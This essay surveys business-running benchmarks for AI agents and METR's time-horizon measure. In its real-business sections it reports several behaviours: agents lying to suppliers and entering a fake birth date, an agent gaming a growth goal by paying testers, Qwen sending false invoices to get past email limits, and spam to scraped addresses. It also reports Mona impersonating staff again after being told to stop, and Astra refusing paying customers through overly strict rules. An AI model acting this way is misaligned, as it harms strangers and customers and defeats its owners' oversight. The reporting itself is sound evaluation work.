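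For example, on day 469, late in its best run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program that modelled payments, cancellations and costs. Its central forecast for the final balance was $12.60 million, and the company finished with $12.63 million. The company already had $12.59 million when the forecast was made, so a guess of no change would have been almost as close.

Chen and colleagues measured planning crudely, by counting how often an agent wrote "if" in its notes. The stronger agents wrote it more. Their notes do contain real plans for different situations, but an agent could write "if" often without ever acting on what it wrote.

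### A shorter run and a different harness

Chen and colleagues tested agents in a shorter run, which left less time for mistakes to add up. They told the agents to make as much money as possible in 50 days, and none of the models they tested finished above $1 million. They concluded that agents are weak at coordinating decisions even for a short-term goal.

Another possible reason is that investments in this simulator pay off slowly. Even the best run was far below its starting balance on day 30, so the right strategy for a 50-day run may be to spend almost nothing. If so, the agents' planning mistake was to invest at all, rather than to manage a growing company badly. Testing a null policy, which takes no actions, and a retuned version of the fixed program would help show which mistake the agents made.

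Competition had a clearer effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better when Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, so part of the difficulty is keeping up with a changing market.

The harness mattered a lot too. In the main experiment, the agents worked in a simple harness that erased their history every simulated week and kept only a file of notes. When Chen and colleagues instead ran Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, both designed for programming, the agents took far fewer turns per simulated day and earned less. Chen and colleagues suspect that the programming instructions built into these products caused the drop, but they couldn't fully inspect those instructions. A provider's own harness therefore doesn't always get the best performance from its model, although models did do better on ARC-AGI-3 with their own providers' memory features.

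### How much money is possible

A balance is easier to interpret when we know the highest one possible. Vyas (2025), in *LemonadeBench*, designed a business simple enough to calculate it. The agent runs a lemonade stand for 30 days. At a price of p dollars, an average hour brings 50 − 10p customers, and each cup costs $0.37 to make. The hourly profit before the $5 cost of staying open is therefore:

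(50 − 10p) × (p − 0.37)

Profit in an average hour, before the $5 cost of opening, is highest at a price of about $2.69, which brings 23.1 customers and $53.59. All 15 possible hours are worth opening for, and because some are busier than others, together they bring in as much as 13.1 average hours. The best daily profit is therefore 13.1 × $53.59 − 15 × $5, or about $627, which comes to $18,811 over 30 days.

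o3, the best of the five OpenAI models Vyas tested in 2025, made $13,301, about 71% of the maximum. It charged an average of $2.24 and opened for 285 of the 450 possible hours. GPT-4.1 mini charged $1 and ran out of lemonade every day. These results show much more about what went wrong than a balance alone. But the maximum assumes that the agent knows the formula from the first day, and a new owner has to lose some money finding out what customers will pay, so 71% somewhat understates how well o3 played with the information it had.

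Vyas also estimated how much each kind of mistake cost by changing one decision at a time and leaving the others as they were. For o3, these losses add up to only about $2,200, although it made $5,500 less than the maximum. The total is smaller than the shortfall because one change may not help much without another, such as opening for longer without buying more lemons.

Nobody can calculate the maximum for CEO-Bench this way. Chen and colleagues loosely estimate it at $2.2 billion, which would put the best run at less than 1% of the maximum. But their calculation has the company starting $9.2 million of research on the first day, when it has only $1 million. They say the figure doesn't represent a strategy that anyone could carry out. The lemonade stand's maximum is a much more useful comparison, but only because that business is so simple.

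### Suppliers played by a language model

The suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 are language models, which can make the results less reliable. A supplier may offer different prices for the same request on different days, and Chen and colleagues warn that it may reward an agent for promises no real supplier would believe. Some agents have also won discounts by lying about what other suppliers charge.

For E-Commerce Bench, Fan and colleagues used fixed rules instead. A program decides each supplier's prices, how far it will lower them and whether it accepts an offer, and a language model only puts the decision into words. About a quarter of the 576 suppliers turn fraudulent, and their rules stay the same in every run. Customers also follow a fixed formula, based partly on data from Alibaba's shopping sites. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money on this benchmark but was poor at avoiding fraud.

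An agent in this simulation starts with 100,000 yuan and can run up to four shops. Messaging suppliers takes 30 minutes of a ten-hour working day and checking the bank balance takes 10, so an agent that checks everything will run out of time to act. GPT-5.6 Sol ended the year with an average of 1.43 million yuan. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but made only a middling profit, so an agent can judge suppliers well without ending with a high balance.

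Even with fixed rules, an agent's results can vary by chance because its own choices vary from run to run. In AutoVend, where every run used the same simulated world and the same seed, the standard deviation of Kimi K3's results was 46% of their average. Fan and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, with fixed rules, a difference in results comes entirely from the agent and not from chance. Fixed rules remove one source of luck, but testers still need several runs.

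They also make it easier to train for the test. Since the code is public, a company could give its model thousands of practice negotiations and teach it exactly when each type of supplier gives in. A language model playing the supplier is less predictable and can respond to arguments its designers didn't anticipate, as a real supplier might. Checking whether its responses are realistic would require comparing it with real wholesalers, as Zhou and colleagues compared simulated customers with people.

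Fixed rules seem better for judging whether an agent reasons well, because the tester can look up the lowest price a supplier would have accepted and see how close the agent came.

### Best run or average

CEO-Bench ranks models by their best run, while Vending-Bench 2 and E-Commerce Bench use averages. This choice can greatly change how good an agent looks. GPT-5.6 Sol's best CEO-Bench run ended with $11.3 million, but it went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. If each bankruptcy counts as zero, its average is $3.8 million. Claude Fable 5's average is between $4.2 million and $8.4 million, depending on how its second surviving run ended.

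Reporting the best run also rewards luck. A gambler who makes only fair bets has a 10% chance of passing Suleyman's test. With three such gamblers, the chance that at least one passes is 27%, and with 24 it is 92%. The 24 versions of the fixed program all faced the same random events, so their results weren't independent like the gamblers' results. But choosing the best version still makes the baseline look better than it would in a new run.

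An average can hide a disastrous run behind a few very good ones. Suppose one agent ends four runs with $15,000 and a fifth with $100, while another ends all five with $11,000. The first has the higher average, at $12,020. Andon Labs also lets readers rank models by the geometric mean, which multiplies the five balances and takes the fifth root. This gives the first agent about $5,500 and the second $11,000, so the second ranks higher. Most owners with only one shop would probably prefer the second agent too.

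An agent's best run is useful for judging whether it can ever run the company well. For an owner about to trust it with real savings, how often it goes bankrupt matters more, and three runs are far too few to estimate that. An agent that goes bankrupt half the time has a one in eight chance of surviving all three.

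## Businesses run with real money

In December 2026, Andon Labs published results from *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, in which three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs had the agents come up with their own business ideas and compete for the highest profit. The businesses launched on 30 November on Pion, Andon Labs' platform for AI-run companies. Each one got a US bank account, a debit card, online payments through Stripe, web hosting, a browser and email (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). An agent could also start other agents to help it.

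The rules banned human help and cold outreach (contacting strangers to sell them something). Agents also had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours, and offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. These rules specify some of what "make me money" leaves out, but not how much of the $1,000 an agent should risk.

The table combines the sales and losses on Andon Labs' page with the revenue Faisal reports. A model's revenue plus its loss is roughly what it spent.

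| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
| Smallest and largest loss | $18, $254 | $95, $503 | $130, $311 |
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 |
| Total spending | $447 | $1,711 | $1,410 |
| Revenue per dollar spent | $0 | $0.41 | $0.09 |

All 12 sales came through Google Ads. Claude earned most of its revenue from two orders for same-day funeral programmes ($338) and four energy-code reports that builders need for permits ($316). The funeral business made the largest loss of the 15, because it spent about $840 to earn $338. Together, the agents spent only about $3,600 of their $15,000.

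These figures leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs hasn't published. That cost could easily be larger than the losses. In a similar test by Bottleneck Labs, the agents spent about $360 on their businesses and $2,800 on model fees.

### What the ranking measures

A policy of doing nothing would have kept all $5,000 and beaten all 15 businesses. Astra came first because it was closest to doing nothing. The ranking is therefore very weak evidence of which model is best at running a business, and Faisal is right that it rewards caution over enterprise.

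Ranking the models by revenue per dollar spent would put Claude first, but an agent could beat Claude on that measure without any business skill. Selling $20 notes for $19 each would score $0.95, more than twice Claude's result. Profit is the better measure once some agents can make one. Until then, a tester should include the null policy on the leaderboard and report sales separately.

Five businesses per model is also a small sample. Randomly reassigning the ten results of Astra and Claude, five to each model, would produce a gap between the two averages at least as large as the real one about 25% of the time. So luck may well explain the order of first and second place, especially since one business caused half of Claude's loss. The same calculation for Astra and Gemini gives only 1.6%, so luck is unlikely to explain that gap. If the results keep varying this much, Andon Labs would need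 roughly 24 businesses per model to have a good chance of detecting a real difference as large as the one it found between Astra and Claude.

Even 24 businesses would all run during the same three days. Several agents chose Christmas products, such as Claude's Santa Picked Up, so a slow week for Christmas shopping would hurt many businesses at once.

The low sales are harder to explain as bad luck. Claude turned 1.7% of its advertising clicks into purchases, while Faisal gives about 4% as typical for campaigns run by people. At 1.7%, Claude's 11 sales imply about 650 clicks, which would have produced about 26 sales at 4%. A business with a true rate of 4% would get 11 or fewer sales from that many clicks less than 1% of the time. But the 4% figure presumably includes established shops with reviews and returning customers, so it's a high standard for a one-day-old website.

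If 4% of clicks had led to orders, with the same average order and no extra delivery costs, Claude's revenue would have been about $1,640. It would have beaten Astra but still lost about $14 per business. Andon Labs concluded that models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. For Claude, "close" looks reasonable on this calculation if model fees are excluded.

### Was it sensible to do so little?

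Astra spent an average of $65 per business on advertising. Andon Labs wrote that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy", and the results for all 15 businesses suggest that this was correct. But an agent can reach a correct conclusion for poor reasons, and Andon Labs thought Astra's came more from pessimism than from data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report.

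Claude had good reason to be cautious about advertising. Its total spending was no more than $2.64 per click, so suppose a click costs $2.50. If 4% of clicks lead to a purchase, each sale requires $62.50 of advertising, almost all of the $63 that Claude's average sale brought in. At 1.7%, each sale requires $147. An agent selling a $60 product should therefore advertise very little, while one selling a $200 product might do well to spend more.

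Astra's tests were too small to settle this for any single business. At $2.50 a click, $65 buys 26 clicks. Even if 4% of visitors would buy, 26 clicks produce no sales about 35% of the time. All five businesses together would have had 130 clicks, with a 0.5% chance of no sales at the 4% rate and an 11% chance at Claude's rate. So Astra had some reason to think its businesses were selling worse than usual, but not enough to conclude that none of them could ever sell.

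Astra's treatment of customers is stronger evidence of poor judgment. Faisal reports that it refused people who were ready to pay because it interpreted the 24-hour limit on delivery too strictly, in one case even though a Santa actor was available in time. Pessimism about advertising can't explain this, because those customers had already arrived. The behavior fits Mowshowitz's more general complaint that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

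The time limit also made experiments less worthwhile, because the run ended before most of them could produce a return. An owner who planned to keep the funeral business would value what the first $840 had revealed about who orders programmes and what they pay. MMM-Bench doesn't score that knowledge, so an agent that cares only about its score should spend less on it than a real owner would.

A tester could check whether Astra was reasoning or just pessimistic by pausing a run on the second day and giving the agent an advertising report that showed either three sales or none. If Astra spent the same small amount in both cases, it had probably decided in advance that selling was hopeless.

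### Agents without a ban on cold outreach

Bottleneck Labs ran two similar tests with fewer rules. The company publishes its experiments on its own website and collects readers' email addresses for news of the next one, so it has a commercial reason to attract attention with alarming headlines. But it has also published the full record of the larger test, so readers can check what the agents did. Andon Labs has a commercial interest too, since it has begun opening Pion to outside users.

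Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the first test. An agent ran GutCheck, an existing iPhone app with 61 users, for 24 hours. The agent had $350, a computer and the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now." It ended with 66 users, $250.50 and no new revenue. The balance fell by $99.50, and the rest of the $447 headline loss was presumably the cost of running the model.

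The agent made some useful changes to the app but spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise it. Bot detection kept it off Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors blocked its advertising accounts at Apple and Meta. It then set up a $99.50 campaign with a service that recruits app testers, and offered the testers an incentive to pay for GutCheck, in effect paying them to become customers.

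Bottleneck Labs called this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the test's designers did not intend. That seems fair, because paid testers are unlikely to keep using the app. The agent also changed the app's price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made it free, which Bottleneck Labs described as panic. It is less clear that this description is fair, because "grow this business" could mean growing users or revenue, and making the app free is a sensible way to get more users.

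The second test ran seven models for 72 hours. Each had $300, an unlocked computer, a bank account, an email address and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports no revenue apart from $5 that one agent, Grok 4.5, paid itself. The agents sent 2,797 emails. Their advertisements appeared 76 times, and their businesses attracted 11 genuine visitors.

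Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check the quality of people's software. It sent free reports to the owners of public code until it reached the limit on its outgoing email. A second email service also blocked it. The agent noticed that Stripe emails every invoice to the customer, so it got around the limits by sending 50 invoices of $49 to $599 to people who had ordered nothing. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was "a legitimate sales action". The invoices totaled $12,350, and Grok sent another $81 worth. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled all the invoices.

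Grok's business rewrote CVs. It collected job seekers' email addresses from a public forum thread and emailed them so often that one person started a new thread to ask who else was getting the messages. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair web pages, sent 20 messages and got no replies. Almost all the agents chose to spend most of their time asleep, including Meta's Muse, which once slept for more than 40 hours.

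The seven agents lost an average of $51 from their bank accounts, less than Astra did in MMM-Bench. A ranking by profit would place Astra below a group of agents that sent spam and false invoices, although those agents also had less money to lose. The bank balance doesn't measure the harm to the people who received the spam and invoices. Nobody had told the agents not to bill strangers, but a competent person wouldn't need to be told. Qwen's doubts also show that it had noticed a possible problem, so asking the owner would have been worthwhile.

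### The office shop and the café

Longer tests give an agent time to recover from a bad start. In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. IntuitionLabs reports that Claudius managed stock, prices and customer orders for several weeks, and at first lost money through a discount scheme and other mistakes. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claudius also gave products away, turned down good deals and claimed to have a body. Claudius also bought tungsten cubes.

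Newer models did much better in the later phase. Technews reports that by the end of 2025, the best ones could run a vending machine at a profit. This is probably the best evidence so far that an agent can make money from a real business, but customers were unusually easy to find. People in an office walk past the machine every day, so the agent doesn't have to advertise to strangers.

People also did the physical work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. Customers could send requests to the agent on Slack. People who work with AI may have been more interested than most shoppers in persuading an agent to give them a discount, so the early losses could exaggerate how easily ordinary customers would exploit one.

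In April 2026, an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, took charge of a much harder business, a café in Stockholm, with a budget of $21,000. Its instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that by mid-May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000. The spending included opening costs, so these totals don't show whether the café made a profit in an ordinary week.

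Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was much worse at ordering supplies. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Some days it ordered too much bread, and other days it ordered too late and the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that old orders had dropped out of the model's limited memory. That could explain repeat orders of gloves but not the tomatoes, which were a mistake the first time.

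Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, because it expected officials to answer a person faster. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that after someone told Mona to stop, it did so again in another colleague's name. Getting the licence sooner could raise the café's profit, so impersonating people would improve the agent's score here. Andon Labs says it formally employs all the staff and runs the café as a controlled setting for finding such failures.

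In September 2026, the café and a shop that Andon Labs had opened in San Francisco were both still losing money, partly because of rent and wages. Andon Labs said that both had improved noticeably as the models got better. But the café's results before and after the change of model are hard to compare, because by September it had also paid its opening costs, found its suppliers and been through a summer. To measure the new model's contribution, Andon Labs could have switched between the old and new models every other week and compared the orders they placed.

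### What a real business adds and removes

Running a real business tests whether an agent can get past checks designed for people. In MMM-Bench, Neon twice entered an invented date of birth. Claude refused to, calling it "a false statement about identity". Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and it asked for human help 21 times. Neon looked the most independent because it completed tasks that the other two handed to a person, but it did so partly by lying. An owner might well prefer an agent that stops and asks.

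Some obstacles come from the test itself. When the GutCheck agent tried to pay for testers, the bank's system for issuing virtual cards was broken, and Bottleneck Labs admitted it hadn't checked that system properly. The agent lost another three hours, an eighth of its run, to a computer crash. That was partly the agent's fault, because it hadn't detected that its browser was using up the memory. The $0 of revenue alone doesn't show which problems came from the agent and which from its tools.

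Real customers also arrive slowly. *Week 2* (Tally, 2026) describes an online business run by an AI named Tally, which had $100, 60 days and a revenue target of $10,000. After two weeks it had earned nothing from about 130 visitors. It had switched from developer tools to visual effects for video games, and the new page had received 19 views in three days. If each view had a 4% chance of producing a sale, 19 views would produce none almost half the time. A simulator can run through a year of sales in a few hours, but an agent selling to real customers may have to wait weeks to find out whether its idea is any good.

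Using a real business removes the common doubt that a model is behaving differently because it has recognised a simulation. 新智元 reports that in Vending-Bench 2, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test, ordered cautiously and even suspected that the people it traded with were fake. In MMM-Bench, it spent more than either of the other models, and it may have taken more risks because it believed its customers were real. But the businesses were also quite different, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

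But a tester can't repeat a real-world test under the same conditions. In Vending-Bench 2, five simulated runs were enough for Andon Labs to estimate GPT-6 Astra's average balance with a margin of about 7%. In MMM-Bench, each model's five businesses had different products and customers, so they were five separate experiments. A bad result could come from a bad idea, a bad advertisement or a weak market.

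A tester could recover some of this control by giving all three models the same product and sending each new visitor to one of their three websites at random. The models would then face the same demand, prices and time of year, and differences in sales would come mainly from how well they sold. Testing whether a model can choose a good idea would need a separate experiment.

Nobody knows the best possible result for a real business, whereas Andon Labs has estimated what a strong strategy could earn in its simulation. For a new business selling funeral programmes, the highest possible profit in three days might be thousands of dollars or nothing. If no profit was possible, the only way to score higher was to spend less.

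### How would a beginner do?

MMM-Bench's leaderboard has no human founders, and the 4% conversion rate is weak evidence of what a beginner could achieve in 77 hours. A beginner who sleeps eight hours a night would have just over 50 hours to choose an idea, build a website and find customers. They would also lack some of the agents' advantages, such as programming knowledge and the ability to write a dozen advertisements in a minute.

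On the other hand, a person has a real date of birth, can agree to terms of service and can pass a test for bots. They could also sell to friends without breaking the ban on contacting strangers. In HustleGPT, most of the money came from people who were following Fall's story, so having friends to sell to could matter more than business skill. Any beginner could do better than all 15 agents by quitting in the first hour, but most would probably lose money or make very little over the three days.

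A fair comparison would give a few dozen beginners the same $1,000, accounts and rules as the agents. Half could sell only to strangers who found them through advertisements, while the other half could use any contacts they had. The first group would be better for judging skill, and the second would show what an owner could expect from hiring a person. Both groups would need an incentive to make a profit, such as a share of it, because otherwise the safest choice would again be to do nothing.

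If most of the beginners in the first group lost between $50 and $300, the agents' losses would mainly show how hard it is to start a business in three days. If half of the beginners made a profit from advertisements alone, the losses would show a weakness in the agents, and the records of the successful beginners would be the first place to look for it.

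## Tasks measured by how long people take

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit, pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses the time they take as a measure of each task's difficulty for agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in skilled-human time, at which METR predicts the agent will have a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

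### How METR works out a horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks that a program could score. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, and the longest took about 30 hours. METR later expanded the set to about 230.

Next, METR times people on the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that these people have about five years of relevant experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and work as fast as they can. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours rather than the ordinary average of 2.5 hours. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, a researcher or an outside expert estimates one.

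Each agent then attempts each task several times, and METR records every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1) to the agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person and p is the agent's predicted chance of success. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also uses the base-2 logarithm, which makes β the change per doubling of task length. METR's notes use the natural logarithm, which changes β but not h. A computer finds the values of h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. Related tasks count for less in this calculation, so 16 variations on one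 puzzle have the same total weight as four unrelated tasks.

Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of 27 hours and a slope of 0.6, meaning that each halving of task length adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so the task length has to be halved 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31 times. The agent's 80% time horizon is therefore 27 / 2^2.31, or about 5.4 hours. The slope is only an illustration, but Kwa and colleagues also found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

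The next table applies the same curve to some of the tasks in the 2025 paper.

| Task | Time for a skilled person | Predicted success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 99.8% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 98.9% |
| Write a script to convert data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes | 95% |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours | 74% |
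| Any task at the horizon | 27 hours | 50% |
| A month's work | 167 hours | 17% |

The last row is far beyond the tasks METR used to fit its earlier curves, so it is little more than a guess.

### What a 27-hour horizon means

A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 27 hours, not to how long an agent can work unattended. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less. But an agent that is stuck could run all night on a task that takes a person twenty minutes.

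The 50% success rate is also an average over different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a user could tell in advance which group a task belonged to, the agent would be much more useful than one that failed at random.

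Some work is worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, according to a METR note by one of the 2025 paper's main authors. The example curve reaches 98% at about 18 minutes. But the author warns against trusting the curve at very high reliability. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, more than the 230 in METR's whole set.

The task also has to be one connected piece of work. Solving 1,000 separate maths problems that take an hour each is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

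### Newcomers and insiders

METR times people who are new to the task, and they may spend much of their time learning how the code fits together. A package's maintainer already knows where the last few bugs were, which files matter, and whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with maintainers on a small set of repairs to METR's own software. The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long. A bug that a maintainer could fix in 20 minutes might therefore count as a task of between 1 hour 40 minutes and 6 hours. Agents' results on these repairs matched their measured horizons when Kwa and colleagues used the contractors' times, so an agent is best compared with a capable contractor who is new to the code.

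If the same ratios applied to longer work, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take an insider 1.5 to 5.4 hours. The ratios probably shrink as tasks get longer, because a newcomer has to learn the code only once and knows some of it by the third day. But for an owner considering whether an agent can replace an experienced employee, the horizon probably still overstates how much of that employee's time the agent would save.

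### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

In March 2025, the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that models would reach a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

Progress then sped up. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. Some models now failed so few of the tasks that METR had little data for fitting a curve, and by May 2026 it was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

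METR's next update therefore used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold when horizons doubled every seven months. If the earlier rate had continued from March 2025, the best horizon in November 2026 would have been only about six hours.

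The forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, show how hard this was to judge at the time. In January 2026, she guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts had been much too conservative. In November, METR reported 27 hours for public models, which is close to her January guess, although METR measured it on different tasks.

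The rate of growth is much more certain than any single horizon. Kinniment and colleagues include their own robustness checks, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's standard analysis treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, but an error as large as the usual difference between two people's times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR overestimated every human time by 50%, every model's horizon would be too long by the same factor and the growth rate wouldn't change. The growth rate would change if the errors were larger on long tasks than on short ones. One likely cause, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test, is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people.

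### Work that a program can't score

Kinniment and colleagues found that the models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. They also gave the models tasks whose results are hard to score. In one, the models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then judged. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. METR itself described them as borderline useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

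Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving at this kind of work too, but from a lower level. Newsroom America gives a plausible reason for the gap. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes long to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

Designing an evaluation resembles starting a business in that someone has to decide what is worth doing before anyone can do it well. A polished evaluation that measures nothing interesting is of little use, like a well-built website that nobody wants to visit. But the two tasks are a very small sample of such work, and the judgments of one organisation's staff partly reflect what that organisation needs.

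### Messier tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions, a definite test of success, and little need for background knowledge. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors that separate such tasks from hard real-world work. The factors include whether resources are limited, whether the task is novel, and whether the environment changes during the work.

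Among tasks that took people equally long, the models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of levelling off on the messier ones. The messiness of real work is therefore a good reason to expect models to have a shorter horizon in a real job, but a weaker reason to expect slower progress.

The vending machine business would count as messy on all three factors. The agent has only $500, its suppliers can close without warning, and a newcomer has to work out from scratch what sells. An agent would probably do worse there than on a software task that takes a person the same number of hours. It is hard to estimate how much worse from METR's results, because even its messier tasks had to be tidy enough for a program to score. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work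 as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

### Criticisms and METR's replies

The most common complaint is that METR has too few long tasks. When it expanded the set in January 2026, 31 tasks took eight hours or more, but METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. The margins of error are wide as a result. For Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

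METR agrees with this criticism and has been adding long tasks, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks.

In a note on its modelling choices, METR calculates that 80% of its estimated task times are within a factor of four of the true time. The tasks with the longest estimates are probably the ones METR has overestimated most, just as the top scorers in an exam were probably a bit lucky. Correcting for this might shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

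Another correction points the other way. If someone works on a task for ten hours and fails, the task probably takes longer than ten hours, but METR leaves that attempt out. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts would lengthen horizons by 28% to 47%. METR says it excludes them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. If both corrections are about right, they nearly cancel out.

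The choice of tasks matters more than either, and METR considers it the main source of uncertainty. About 15% of the tasks in its earlier set are public. Removing them cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few difficult machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. METR thinks those scores are probably genuine, rather than a result of the model having seen the tasks in training, because it is good at this type of problem in general. Anthropic also told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

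The shape of the curve can also produce odd results. METR took Opus 4.6's record and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This made the record strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which kept it higher on long tasks. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. METR tried several other curves, including one that treats failure like death in a survival study (the simplest case is a constant chance of failing per minute). For recent models, reasonable alternatives shorten the 50% horizon by up to 35%, which is well within the published margins of error.

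Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned whether a task's difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the time it takes people. They reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks, letting the data determine the relationship, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mainly affects how we should read the progress of older models, since today's horizons fall on the part of the scale where difficulty rises steadily. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

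METR's tasks cover a narrow range of subjects, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found fairly similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. One of the 2025 paper's authors put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. METR replies that horizons also grew exponentially in the other fields, from different starting points, and that the long-run growth rate was always the more important finding.

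The same author mentions a result more relevant to a goal like making money. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, and found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. Price should be a decent guide to how many hours an engineer needs, so by METR's method, models should fail more often on the expensive jobs. The author doesn't know why they didn't. An agent choosing freelance work could benefit by taking the best-paid jobs it could do, but nobody could predict its income from its time horizon.

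Some of the criticism is about how people interpret the graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and businesspeople post it online, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR rejects that inference because most jobs don't consist of well-specified tasks that a program can score.

### What a business adds

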